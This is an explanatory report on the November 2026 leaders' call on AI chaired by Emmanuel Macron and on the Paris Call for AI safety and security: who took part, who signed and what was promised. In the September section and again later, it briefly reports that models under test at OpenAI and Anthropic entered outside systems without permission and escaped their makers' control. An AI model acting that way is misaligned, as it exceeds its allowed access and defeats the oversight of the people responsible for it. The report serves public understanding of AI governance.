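# The leaders' call on AI chaired by Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026

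## What was the leaders' call of 9 November 2026, and what led to it?

On Monday 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, chaired a discussion about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Some participants met at his official residence, the Élysée Palace in Paris, and others joined by video. Macron put their number at around 50, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, and they included researchers, heads of government and leaders of the big AI companies. At 17:18 London time the UK prime minister's office released a readout (a government's short public account of a conversation between leaders) titled *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). A little over two hours later the Élysée published a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies that signed it included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft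 and Mistral, as Ana-Maria Stanciuc of The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

The leaders' call was a conversation, distinct from the Paris Call, which is a written appeal (in French, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026). The title of the UK government's readout reads as if Macron and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had spoken alone on the telephone, but its first sentence makes clear that Burnham joined a larger discussion. The Élysée called the same event a meeting, heading its communiqué "réunion IA et sécurité".

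The text concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The signatories argue that the development, use and effects of these models cross national borders, and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

Two remedies, independent evaluation and incident reporting, recur in the diplomacy of 2026. In an independent evaluation, someone other than the developer tests what a model can do and what risks it carries. The evaluators depend on the developer for access, so how much access they get matters about as much as the principle of independent evaluation. In incident reporting, a company tells the authorities or other developers when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. Other developers can then check their own systems for the same fault.

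The UK readout mentions the AI Security Institute and the G20 presidency. The institute is the UK government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, and Burnham offered its expertise to the other participants. The presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, rotates each year, and the country that holds it sets the agenda. The UK holds it in 2027.

In the preamble to the Paris Call, the signatories credit five earlier efforts. The oldest is the Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies began in 2023 and which led to a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The second is the Frontier Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to address severe risks. The other three are from 2026: a G7 meeting at Evian, a session of the United Nations Security Council, and a document titled "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".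 Macron's own AI summit in Paris in February 2025 is missing, which is a little odd in a French text, although the list is not presented as complete.

### Evian, June 2026

On 17 June, at the G7 summit France hosted in Evian-les-Bains, the leaders had a working lunch with more than a dozen AI executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), written the day before, John Kirton of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto found only one earlier formal summit session with company leaders in the group's 52 years, a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011, also under a French president.

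A dispute over access to AI models overshadowed the lunch. The week before, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline to comply, but disputed that the government's security concern justified the step. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), Macron thought it a good thing that US officials now recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist".

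Macron's requests followed from that quarrel. He urged the wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI, starting with their security and cybersecurity agencies, and pressed the United States not to keep the best models to itself. He warned that American companies could lose value if the US government could cut off their customers' access at will, and said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. He said democracies also wanted to keep advanced systems away from authoritarian regimes. Much of the argument in June was about who gets the models, and less of it was about whether they are safe for anyone to have.

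The request from Altman, the head of OpenAI, was closer to what came later. He told the leaders that companies should not decide the technology's future alone, and asked for an international forum that would set globally accepted testing standards, provide impartial expert analysis of capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate. The proposal was fairly mild, because the forum he described was a venue for discussion with no power to stop a company from releasing a model. Still, he was proposing common testing standards to the G7 leaders, and his own company would have to meet them.

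The lunch seems to have settled little. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, told the Associated Press that participants had discussed a number of proposals, and said, "I think the consensus was we need something". Kirton had expected more because he thought two shocks had brought the leaders' interests closer together: the American ban and Anthropic's Mythos model, which had exposed weaknesses in government and private cybersecurity. He also pointed out that G7 members had complied with 74% of their earlier commitments on AI and quantum technology, by the research group's scoring. But that score measures how well governments keep existing commitments, and Gomez's remark suggests that the leaders at Evian had not yet agreed on a new one.

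### September at the United Nations

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had entered real outside systems without permission. After that, the diplomacy focused less on access and more on control.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was among the first leaders to act. By mid-September he was contacting colleagues abroad about AI and preparing to raise it at the UN General Assembly, the technology site Digi.no reported in *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He was responding to a series of warnings from inside the industry, including one that Evan Hubinger, a researcher and team leader at Anthropic, had posted the week before. Støre compared AI companies to arms manufacturers, arguing that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three weapons companies had announced that they were losing control of their products.

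On 21 September, at the start of the UN's week of leaders' meetings, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal. Stubb's office published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Paris Call quotes this title in its preamble, so the "Call for Control" is the Norwegian and Finnish initiative. The Dutch government also published the text, so some coverage presents it as a Dutch document.

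The leaders addressed their requests to different parties:

- They asked companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to judge the risks.
- They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, to share reports of serious safety incidents, and to make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
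- They asked UN member states to explore a new international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross agreed thresholds of capability.

The last item goes further than Altman's forum, since verification means checking whether companies or states do what they promised. The first item is vague because the leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing without naming a law or regulator that would require it.

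At the launch Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries, in the Finnish-language announcement *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The signatures bear this out, if one allows for two from Finland and one from Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. The countries were:

| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia |
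| Rest of Europe | Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Elsewhere | Canada, Australia, Singapore |

The appeal stayed open for others to join, and a day later Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the Commission as signatories in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Stanciuc listed the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India as the large countries that had not signed. Italy does not appear among the signatories either, so Canada and Germany were the only G7 members to have signed by then. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so the governments with the most direct authority over those companies had not signed.

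France and the UK both had plans of their own. Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) that Burnham, the British prime minister, wanted to use the G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. According to the news agency NTB in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, critics attacked him for not joining the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, and he replied from the UN podium that the British plan could include initiatives like Norway's.

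France held the Security Council's presidency in September, and at its request the members met on 23 September to consider what AI means for international peace and security. Altman attended in New York. Amodei took part remotely, as did Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's models had broken into in July. The Council had discussed AI since 2023, but summoning the heads of the companies was new.

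The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, set out the French reasoning a month later in an essay for the journal Le Grand Continent, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He tied the meeting directly to the summer's incidents, which he noted had happened even though the companies had already promised to make their models more secure. He added that governments knew only about the cases that had reached them, and he thought it naive to suppose that there were no others. This is a strong argument for incident reporting. His point about the companies' promises is more awkward for French diplomacy, because it counts against relying on such promises, and the Paris Call would contain more of them.

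### From the defence council to the Élysée meeting

On 14 October, Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI. A defence council is a closed meeting of the president, senior ministers and the heads of the armed forces and intelligence services. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, interpreted the choice of topic as a sign that Macron now ranked AI with nuclear matters and space. But Loupia also noted that French companies' security obligations still depended on a cybersecurity bill that the National Assembly had not debated in full session, almost two years after the European Union's deadline. The council met less than four weeks before the leaders' call and may have helped to prepare it, but this is a guess based on the dates.

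News of the November meeting became public the Friday before, when Intelligence Online, which covers the intelligence world, published *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The article placed the meeting within something called "Global Tech Thinkers". The outlet's English edition translated the subject as "AI security", while the Élysée's English title for the declaration uses "safety and security". The French *sécurité* can cover protection against both attackers and accidents, and the summer's incidents had involved some of each, with models escaping their makers' control and then behaving like intruders.

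A link with the Paris Peace Forum, a conference on international cooperation that France launched in 2018, is harder to establish. The name "Paris Call" is a possible hint, since Macron launched an earlier Paris Call, on trust and security in cyberspace, during the week of the first forum. But the forum does not appear in Downing Street's readout or the new Paris Call's preamble, and Intelligence Online gives only "Global Tech Thinkers" as the setting in its summary.

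That summary also describes a smaller event than the one that took place. It lists practitioners, researchers and people from industry, with an emphasis on European specialists, but no heads of government. Yet three days later Burnham was on the call, and so was Stubb, according to an Agence France-Presse report that Teige (2026) cites in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. Perhaps the Élysée added the leaders late, or the announcement covered only the people Macron had invited to attend in Paris.

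## Who took part, and who signed the declaration?

Macron named none of the roughly fifty participants in his post on X of 9 November, which Stanciuc reproduced in full. Most of the names come from the Élysée through the German news agency dpa, whose report Al Bayan published in Arabic as *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

According to dpa, the Élysée listed the leaders of eight countries besides France: Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland, Japan, the United Kingdom, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, as did representatives of the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that works on economic policy. The technology executives included Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft.

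Published accounts name three of the eight leaders: Burnham, Finnish president Stubb and Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi. Takaichi joined online, as Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*. She spoke about the use of advanced AI in cyberattacks and about loss of control, and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. Norway's participant was presumably Støre, the prime minister, given his part in the September appeal.

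Dpa also pointed out that the list of participants included no official representative of the European Union, although the EU sets common rules for its members. The EU's absence is odd because von der Leyen had signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal seven weeks earlier. Germany had also signed that appeal but is not among the eight countries dpa named. It is not known whether France invited the EU or Germany.

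### Was everyone on video?

The meeting was almost certainly mixed, with some participants at the Élysée and others on video. Macron wrote "à Paris et en visio" (in Paris and by video) in his post, and Intelligence Online had earlier reported invitations to the palace. The photograph above Stanciuc's article also shows a meeting at the Élysée, with leaders and AI executives joining by video, according to its caption. However, dpa describes the talks as taking place by video link, and Stanciuc writes that around 50 people joined by video, which would leave nobody in the room with Macron. That figure is almost certainly the total for both groups.

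The people who attended in person are harder to identify than those who joined by video. Stanciuc notes that the Paris Peace Forum opened the same day with AI as one of its main topics, so some experts may have been in Paris anyway.

### Why the UK's "call" and the Élysée's "meeting" are one event

Downing Street's call and the Élysée's meeting appear to have been the same event. The best evidence is that the Élysée's list of participants, as reported by dpa, includes the United Kingdom. The Prime Minister's Office wrote that Burnham had "joined a call chaired by" Macron on artificial intelligence that day, which implies that several people were on it. The date, subject and chairman all match. The different wording fits a meeting held partly by video, with Burnham calling in and others at the palace. Jiji Press likewise wrote of a "meeting" that Takaichi joined online. Nothing published points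 to a second international conversation on AI chaired by Macron that Monday, although he could have held one.

### The six governments

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the fullest list of signatories, with six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations. Stanciuc lists the same six countries and ten companies, and dpa lists the same countries.

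The governments on the list are France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. France is the only one that had not already signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal in September. The other 15 of the 20 countries behind that appeal are not on the list, though many of them may not have had the chance to sign, since only eight foreign leaders were on the call.

Ten companies also signed the declaration, whereas none had signed in September. They include three large American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft), the best-known model developers in France and Canada (Mistral AI and Cohere, respectively), and Hugging Face. The other four are smaller or more specialised: Black Forest Labs (a German maker of image models), Domyn (an Italian company focused on regulated industries such as finance), Sakana AI (a research company in Tokyo) and Synthesia (a London company that makes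 AI-generated video).

Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc reports, and no Chinese company is on the list. Google's absence is probably the most important, because it competes directly with OpenAI and Anthropic on frontier models, and because Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, had attended the Evian lunch in June. The promise OpenAI and Anthropic made about frontier models does not cover Google, the other main Western developer.

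The civil society signatories are LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation; SaferAI, led by Henry Papadatos; AI Safety Connect, led by Nicolas Miailhe; and Ifri, a French institute for international relations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde signed for Ifri. Stanciuc describes LawZero as one of several research groups "supporting" the declaration, while the Canadian government lists all four organisations as signatories. The difference matters little in practice, because none of the four builds frontier models commercially or regulates those who do.

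### A second official list, with nine governments

On the morning of 10 November, the Dutch government published a different list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It has the same six governments plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine. It also has nine companies, not including Sakana AI, and no civil society organisations.

This is a serious conflict. The Netherlands is a signatory, and its foreign ministry had every reason to get the list right. If the Dutch version is correct, Macron gained the support of three governments that had not joined the September appeal, two of them in the G7, and the UK signed a French AI declaration after refusing to sign one in 2025.

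One possible explanation is that the three governments signed late. The Canadian government wrote that the declaration "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated", and the Dutch page went up about ten hours after the last recorded change to the Canadian one. The wording also offers some support for this. The Canadian text lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management in the sentence on what the participants agreed was urgent. The Dutch text and the Élysée's English version add "verification". The Canadian government posted its page almost an hour before the Élysée did, so it may have been working from an older draft.

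But an update should only add names, and the Dutch list also omits five: Sakana AI and the four civil society organisations. The Dutch government also dates every signature to Monday 9 November, so it is unlikely that more governments joined overnight. And the nine governments on its list are exactly France plus the eight countries whose leaders, according to dpa, took part. Someone in The Hague seems to have mistaken a list of the leaders on the call, or of those France hoped would sign, for the list of signatories.

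Later reports also support the shorter list. Stanciuc still counted six countries on the evening of 10 November, more than nine hours after the Dutch page appeared. Ziegler (2026), *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, published on 11 November by a German-language site on Japanese affairs, includes a caption stating that Takaichi did not sign the final document. Ziegler may have relied on the shorter list, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. Still, Jiji Press reported on Takaichi's part in the meeting without mentioning a signature, and a Japanese news agency would probably mention it if the prime minister had signed an international declaration.

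There is less evidence about the UK. Downing Street did not mention the declaration in its readout, but it published the readout more than two hours before the Élysée released the text, so the omission is only weak evidence that the UK did not sign. Six governments is the better-supported number. Only a statement from London, Tokyo or Freetown, or a correction from The Hague, would settle the number.

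The table compares the participants with both lists. "Not confirmed" means that neither dpa nor the governments quoted above said the party was on the call, though it may well have been.

| Party | On the call | Signed, according to Canada | Signed, according to the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Yes (chair) | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
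| United Kingdom, Japan, Sierra Leone | Yes | No | Yes |
| United States | Yes (Bessent) | No | No |
| United Nations, OECD | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | Yes (Altman, Amodei, Smith) | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia | Not confirmed | Yes | Yes |
| Sakana AI | Not confirmed | Yes | No |
| LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | Not confirmed | Yes | No |
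| Google, Meta | Not confirmed | No | No |
| China, European Union | Not confirmed | No | No |

### Did Macron get commitments "from all"?

Macron wrote in his post that "nous avons obtenu des engagements de tous" (we obtained commitments from all) on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

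This is not true on either list if a commitment means a signature. Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign. The UN and the OECD had representatives on the call but are on neither list. The UK, Japan and Sierra Leone also took part but are missing from the Canadian list. The longer list has only 20 names, compared with about fifty participants, though the comparison is rough because one organisation may have sent several people and some researchers came as individuals.

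More charitably, Macron may have meant that everyone who spoke had backed the three priorities aloud. Open Magazine reported roughly this, saying participants "backed" independent assessments, faster alerts and accountability. Or by "all" he may have meant every kind of participant, since the signatories include governments, companies and researchers. Either could be true, but nobody outside the call can check the first without a transcript. The list of signatories is a safer guide to who committed to anything, because a government risks very little by voicing support in a closed meeting, and nobody can hold it to the details afterwards.

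### Why some did not sign

The British and American governments have not publicly explained why they are missing from the six, and neither have Japan, Sierra Leone, China, Google or Meta. It is unclear whether France even asked China, Google or Meta. According to Ziegler's headline, Takaichi declined to agree to international rules, but the caption supports only the weaker claim that Takaichi did not sign a document.

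The British absence, if it was one, has a precedent. In February 2025 Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, a two-day gathering of world leaders, technology executives, academics and civil society groups. The UK, then under Keir Starmer, refused to sign the summit's joint declaration. Downing Street said the same day that the declaration did not match British policy on the balance between opportunity and security, as the Press Association reported in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). A spokesman said the text did not offer enough "practical clarity" on global governance or deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security and the challenge AI poses to it.

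The United States had also refused to sign. Reports at the time suggested that American officials disliked the wording, which was said to include references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". This raised the suspicion that Britain was following the United States, which Downing Street denied: "This isn't about the US. This is about our own national interest". Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters reported that the Americans gave no immediate reason. However, the vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

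The UK refused to sign the declaration, but a government spokesperson said it agreed with much of the text. The spokesperson added that the UK had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Starmer's spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest and would keep working with France.

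Those reasons don't fit 2026 well. The complaint in 2025 was that the text avoided national security, but cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control are central to the Paris Call. There is also a new prime minister, Burnham, who began his remarks on the call by thanking Macron for his work on international cooperation.

The list of signatories that the Prime Minister of Canada published for the 2025 summit declaration includes at least 58 states, among them China, India, Germany and Japan. Of the six governments listed for the Paris Call, all but Bahrain had also signed in 2025. The format explains part of the drop, since a summit brings in far more governments than a video call with eight foreign leaders. China's absence matters more than the drop in numbers, because the governments that signed in 2026 have no authority over Chinese developers and, with the United States also missing, little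 over most American ones.

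## What does the UK government say was discussed?

In three short paragraphs, Downing Street reported that Burnham thanked Macron, spoke about AI's potential in treating cancer and dementia, warned about risk, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, and described the UK's plans for AI during its G20 presidency. Burnham had said most of this at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, generally more forcefully.

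### Burnham's UN speech

The speech was Burnham's first to the General Assembly as prime minister. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that he argued elected governments should make the fundamental decisions about AI, and that he wanted the UK to act as an "honest broker" in drawing up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. The standards were meant to make AI development safe and give governments enough transparency and access to prepare for what the models could do.

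Burnham thought AI needed the approach governments took to the 2008 financial crisis, when they agreed on common principles through the G20 and then applied them at home, according to Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*. He also promised new British laws if the public needed them for protection, according to a Newsroom America summary, *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026).

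A few hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. Yet Burnham also used his speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure. Stan (2026) pointed out in *'Rise to this moment'* that he gave no further detail. Burnham was therefore proposing global rules while moving closer to the government most openly opposed to them. This awkward combination may explain some of the mild language in the November readout.

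### Thanks, medicine and risk

The thanks to Macron were partly a courtesy. When Macron visited London on 3 September, Burnham began by thanking him for the loan of the Bayeux Tapestry, according to Downing Street's readout, *PM meeting with President Macron of France* (2026). In November the thanks were for his work on international cooperation on AI. Downing Street did not specify which work, but the most likely candidates are the Evian lunch, the Security Council meeting and the call itself.

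The subject of the thanks may have been new, though. The September readout covers small boats, trade, Ukraine and the Middle East, but not AI. At the UN, Burnham singled out Norway's initiative for praise.

The UK government had made Burnham's point about medicine before the call. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), listed "harnessing AI for good" among his aims for New York, and the same phrase appears in the November readout. Stan reported that Burnham said in his speech there that AI was already speeding up cancer diagnosis in the UK. A year earlier, the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, had told the General Assembly about AI's uses in cancer diagnosis and drugs in *The United Kingdom does not stand up for one nation's rights*.

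Dementia seems to be the new example. The focus also shifts slightly from diagnosis to treatment. Burnham had said AI was already improving diagnosis, but Downing Street wrote only of its "potential" in treatment and named no drug, trial or research programme.

"Clear eyed" is a stock phrase of Burnham's. He used it about Russia in his UN speech (Burnham, 2026, *PM speech at UNGA*) and, three weeks later, about attempts to destabilise democracies (Burnham, 2026, *PM statement to the House of Commons*). Downing Street did not name any AI risk that he wanted the other leaders to be clear-eyed about, so the phrase is largely uninformative here.

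He had been more specific in New York. He expected AI to disrupt jobs, called it a multiplier of risk, and said that people should heed warnings from inside the industry that it could threaten humanity's existence. The readout alone doesn't show whether he toned this down for the call or his staff toned it down in the summary.

### What the AI Security Institute could offer

The offer of the institute's expertise is the most concrete item in the readout. It may also be the newest, since none of the press accounts of the UN speech mentions Burnham making such an offer.

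The institute's main asset is its experience of testing. To test a frontier model well, a government needs specialists who can design the tests, enough computing power to run them, and access to the model, ideally before its release. Few governments have all three. The institute could share its methods, train other countries' evaluators or run tests jointly with them. Downing Street did not say which of these Burnham had in mind, or whether anyone took up the offer.

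The institute already does some of this through an international network. Ten members set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The members compare ways of measuring what advanced models can do and try to agree on good practice. This helps lay the groundwork for common standards, because governments can't compare their results if they test for different things. But the network is for exchanging knowledge, and coordinating it gives the UK no authority over the other members or over any developer.

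Several governments on the leaders' call already had this channel. France, Canada, Japan and the United States are members of the network, and Finland and the Netherlands are linked to it through the EU. Norway, Bahrain and Sierra Leone are outside it, so Burnham's offer would probably have been most useful to them.

How much the institute can offer depends on what the companies let it see. Koopman wrote in September that it still relied heavily on their voluntary cooperation, and that Anthropic had declined to let it test the company's latest model before release. Hits Radio reported that British officials had told developers they expected full visibility of new models, and had threatened legislation to get it. A House of Commons committee had called Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on 13 October, where it planned to ask whether the law should require independent testing before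 release. The UK can share its testing methods freely, but it may be less free to share results if companies attach conditions to the access they give.

Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, was more positive about this access. He told reporters in September that the UK had "special access" to American models through the institute, and that this was partly why the government would want to stay aligned with the United States. He still thought Burnham should have signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, and offered to broker agreement on it with the Americans. If he was right about the government's motives, they could also explain why the UK is missing from the more reliable list of Paris Call signatories. But he was speaking weeks before the Paris Call existed, and the government has not confirmed his explanation.

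### The G20 and international standards

Burnham said on the call that AI would be "at the top of the agenda" for the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. He had made much the same promise at the UN, where he said he would put it "at the heart" of the presidency. Downing Street had already announced in September that the leaders' summit would take place in Manchester in November 2027.

The choice of forum matters more than the wording because the G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the September appeal or the Paris Call. Burnham argued at the UN that Britain was well placed to bring such countries together because it was America's closest ally and had deep ties to the EU and working relations with China, India and Brazil. However, the G20 works by consensus. The UK can use its presidency to choose what the leaders discuss, but it cannot make Trump accept a text he has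 already rejected in principle.

Downing Street's language on standards was weaker in November than Burnham's had been in September. He had wanted to agree on a single set of global standards. According to the readout, the UK "would look to advance work on international AI standards", which it could do by holding a few expert meetings.

The word "standards" is also ambiguous. It can mean technical standards, such as an agreed method for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack, or rules that developers must follow. In the UN speech Burnham clearly wanted something closer to rules, since he tied the standards to transparency, access and safety. The readout fits either meaning. It also leaves out his promise of new laws and his plan to bring Norway's initiative into the G20 work, which is a little surprising if Norway's prime minister was on the call.

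Burnham's staff may have compressed a longer statement, or he may have chosen softer words because Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was taking part. He is less likely to have scaled back his goal, because he was still seeking a G20 deal when he warned MPs on 30 November that AI could outpace human control, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

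### What Downing Street left out

The UK government's readout does not mention that any companies took part. It names only Macron besides Burnham, and reports only Burnham's remarks. Macron announced three priorities that day. The readout touches on one of them, independent evaluation, indirectly through the offer of the institute's help. It does not mention the other two, faster alerts after serious incidents and more responsibility for developers.

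Downing Street has given more detail in other readouts. For a call about Ukraine on 21 November 2025, it named all the leaders in the title and first sentence of *PM call with President Macron of France, Chancellor Merz of Germany* (2025). It also reported their shared position that any solution must fully involve Ukraine and preserve its sovereignty. The readout of Macron's visit in September 2026 reports three times that the two leaders agreed on something, whereas the readout of the 9 November 2026 call reports no agreement.

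This is some evidence, though not strong, that the UK did not think the call had produced an agreement it wanted to advertise. The comparison is uneven because four leaders took part in the Ukraine call and two in the September meeting, and it is much easier to sum up what four people agreed than what fifty did. Naming only some of the fifty might also have offended the rest. The readout of another large call that included companies would be a better comparison.

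Timing is a simpler possible explanation for the declaration's absence from the British readout. Downing Street published the readout at 17:18 GMT, about two and a quarter hours before the Élysée posted the Paris Call. A British press officer could hardly have linked to a text that France had not released, and announcing it first would have been rude to the host.

Still, the timing does not fully explain why the readout omits the declaration. If the Canadian government did work from an earlier draft, Downing Street may well have had one too and known that a declaration was coming. It could have mentioned one in general terms, waited to publish, or added a line later, but the time stamps on the readout show no revision after 17:18. The omission is consistent with the government having decided not to sign, but also with the press office having moved on to the next day's business.

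Downing Street's account also does not mention children. The day after the call, Macron said he wanted to ban AI wherever it threatened them, according to Euronews' *Macron wants AI banned wherever it threatens children* (2026). The omission suggests that Burnham did not make children one of his main points on the call. It does not show whether Macron or anyone else raised the subject, since Downing Street did not report what they said.

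### What a readout can prove

The readout is good evidence that Burnham joined the call, since the British government had no reason to invent that. It is also the best evidence of what the government was willing to tell the public. Even if Burnham phrased it differently on the call, his office has put in writing that AI will be at the top of the G20 agenda, and MPs and journalists can quote that to him in 2027 if it isn't.

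Downing Street summarised the Prime Minister's remarks in ordinary official language without quotation marks, so readers cannot tell which words were his and which were his staff's. Aides could have drafted most of the text from his speaking notes before the call began. Downing Street did not say how long the call lasted, when he spoke or how anyone responded.

The readout leaves out parts of the discussion, such as Takaichi's points about cyberattacks and loss of control. The French account seems to overstate what was agreed. The Paris Call says that the day's discussions had revealed three areas of consensus, the first of them the need for "a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". Bessent is unlikely to have agreed to this in any demanding sense, seven weeks after Trump's speech at the UN. Macron had an interest in presenting a broad agreement, and Burnham, whose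 own summit was a year away, in presenting the UK's plans. Nobody has published a transcript or detailed notes from a third participant, which would help to reconcile the two accounts.

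## What did the declaration commit its signatories to do?

The signatories of the Paris Call promised to work on a common way of testing frontier models, to take responsibility for safety according to their role, and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines, named nobody to check on them and agreed no penalties. Some of the promises are still fairly firm, usually those where the signatories "commit" to something rather than only "recognize" or "acknowledge" it.

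The Dutch list of signatories is doubtful, but there is no particular reason to distrust the Dutch copy of the text. The preamble on Government.nl is the same as the one in the Élysée's English version.

### The aim and the areas of consensus

The signatories say they aim to lay the foundations for "safe adoption" of AI. They want people and businesses to use it widely, and they treat safety largely as a condition for that. The word "adoption" occurs four times in about 900 words. This emphasis probably made it easier for companies that sell AI to sign the text.

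They then list three areas of consensus from the day's discussions: a predictable regulatory framework; quick results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification; and rigorous evaluation standards. The list describes what participants supposedly agreed on but doesn't oblige anyone to act.

The commitments barely cover parts of it. No government promises to pass a law, which a regulatory framework would normally need, and none of the commitments mention verification. The version from the Prime Minister of Canada lacks the word "verification". If that version is an earlier draft, someone added the word late without adding a matching commitment.

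Macron's three priorities roughly match the three commitments. The last priority is more responsibility for developers. Open Magazine reported an agreement to "hold" developers accountable, but Macron's verb, "responsabiliser", can simply mean encouraging someone to act responsibly, and that weaker meaning fits the text better.

### A common framework for evaluation

The first commitment is for policy makers, researchers and developers to jointly establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, based on existing frameworks. Shared technical standards, tools and methods would support the framework and would have to keep up as models improve.

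The signatories want the framework to focus on dangerous misuse and on loss of control over models. Their main examples of misuse are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The control risks they mention are growing autonomy and misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

A common framework would make developers' results comparable by using the same tests under the same conditions. Without one, if one developer reports that its model completed 3 of 10 hacking tasks and another reports 40 of 100, a government cannot tell which model is more dangerous. The tasks may differ in difficulty, and one developer may have allowed its model more attempts or better tools.

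The signatories did not assign anyone to write the framework. They recognised that existing networks can help make results comparable, and named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. That network is best placed to do the work, but the UK, which coordinates it, probably did not sign the declaration.

They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. It could hold benchmarks, risk assessments, stress test results and protocols for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. This is one of the easiest promises to check, because anyone can see whether the repository exists. But the signatories set no date for it, named no host and did not say who decides which findings are sensitive. Almost all findings about the most dangerous abilities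 might be sensitive, because details such as how a model helped to design a pathogen would be useful to people who want to cause harm.

If the tests are published, developers can train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then stop measuring what they used to measure. A workable repository would probably have to keep some tests private, but the signatories do not discuss this.

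### Responsibility, outside testing and shutdown

In the second commitment of the Paris Call, the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, with oversight by national authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. This opening sentence looks like the strictest in the declaration.

However, the commitment covers only standards that a competent national authority has set or recognised. In a country without such standards, there is nothing to comply with. The wording also fits the European Union badly, because the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models there, is not a national authority. The drafters presumably meant to include the Commission, but a company's lawyers could argue that the wording excludes it.

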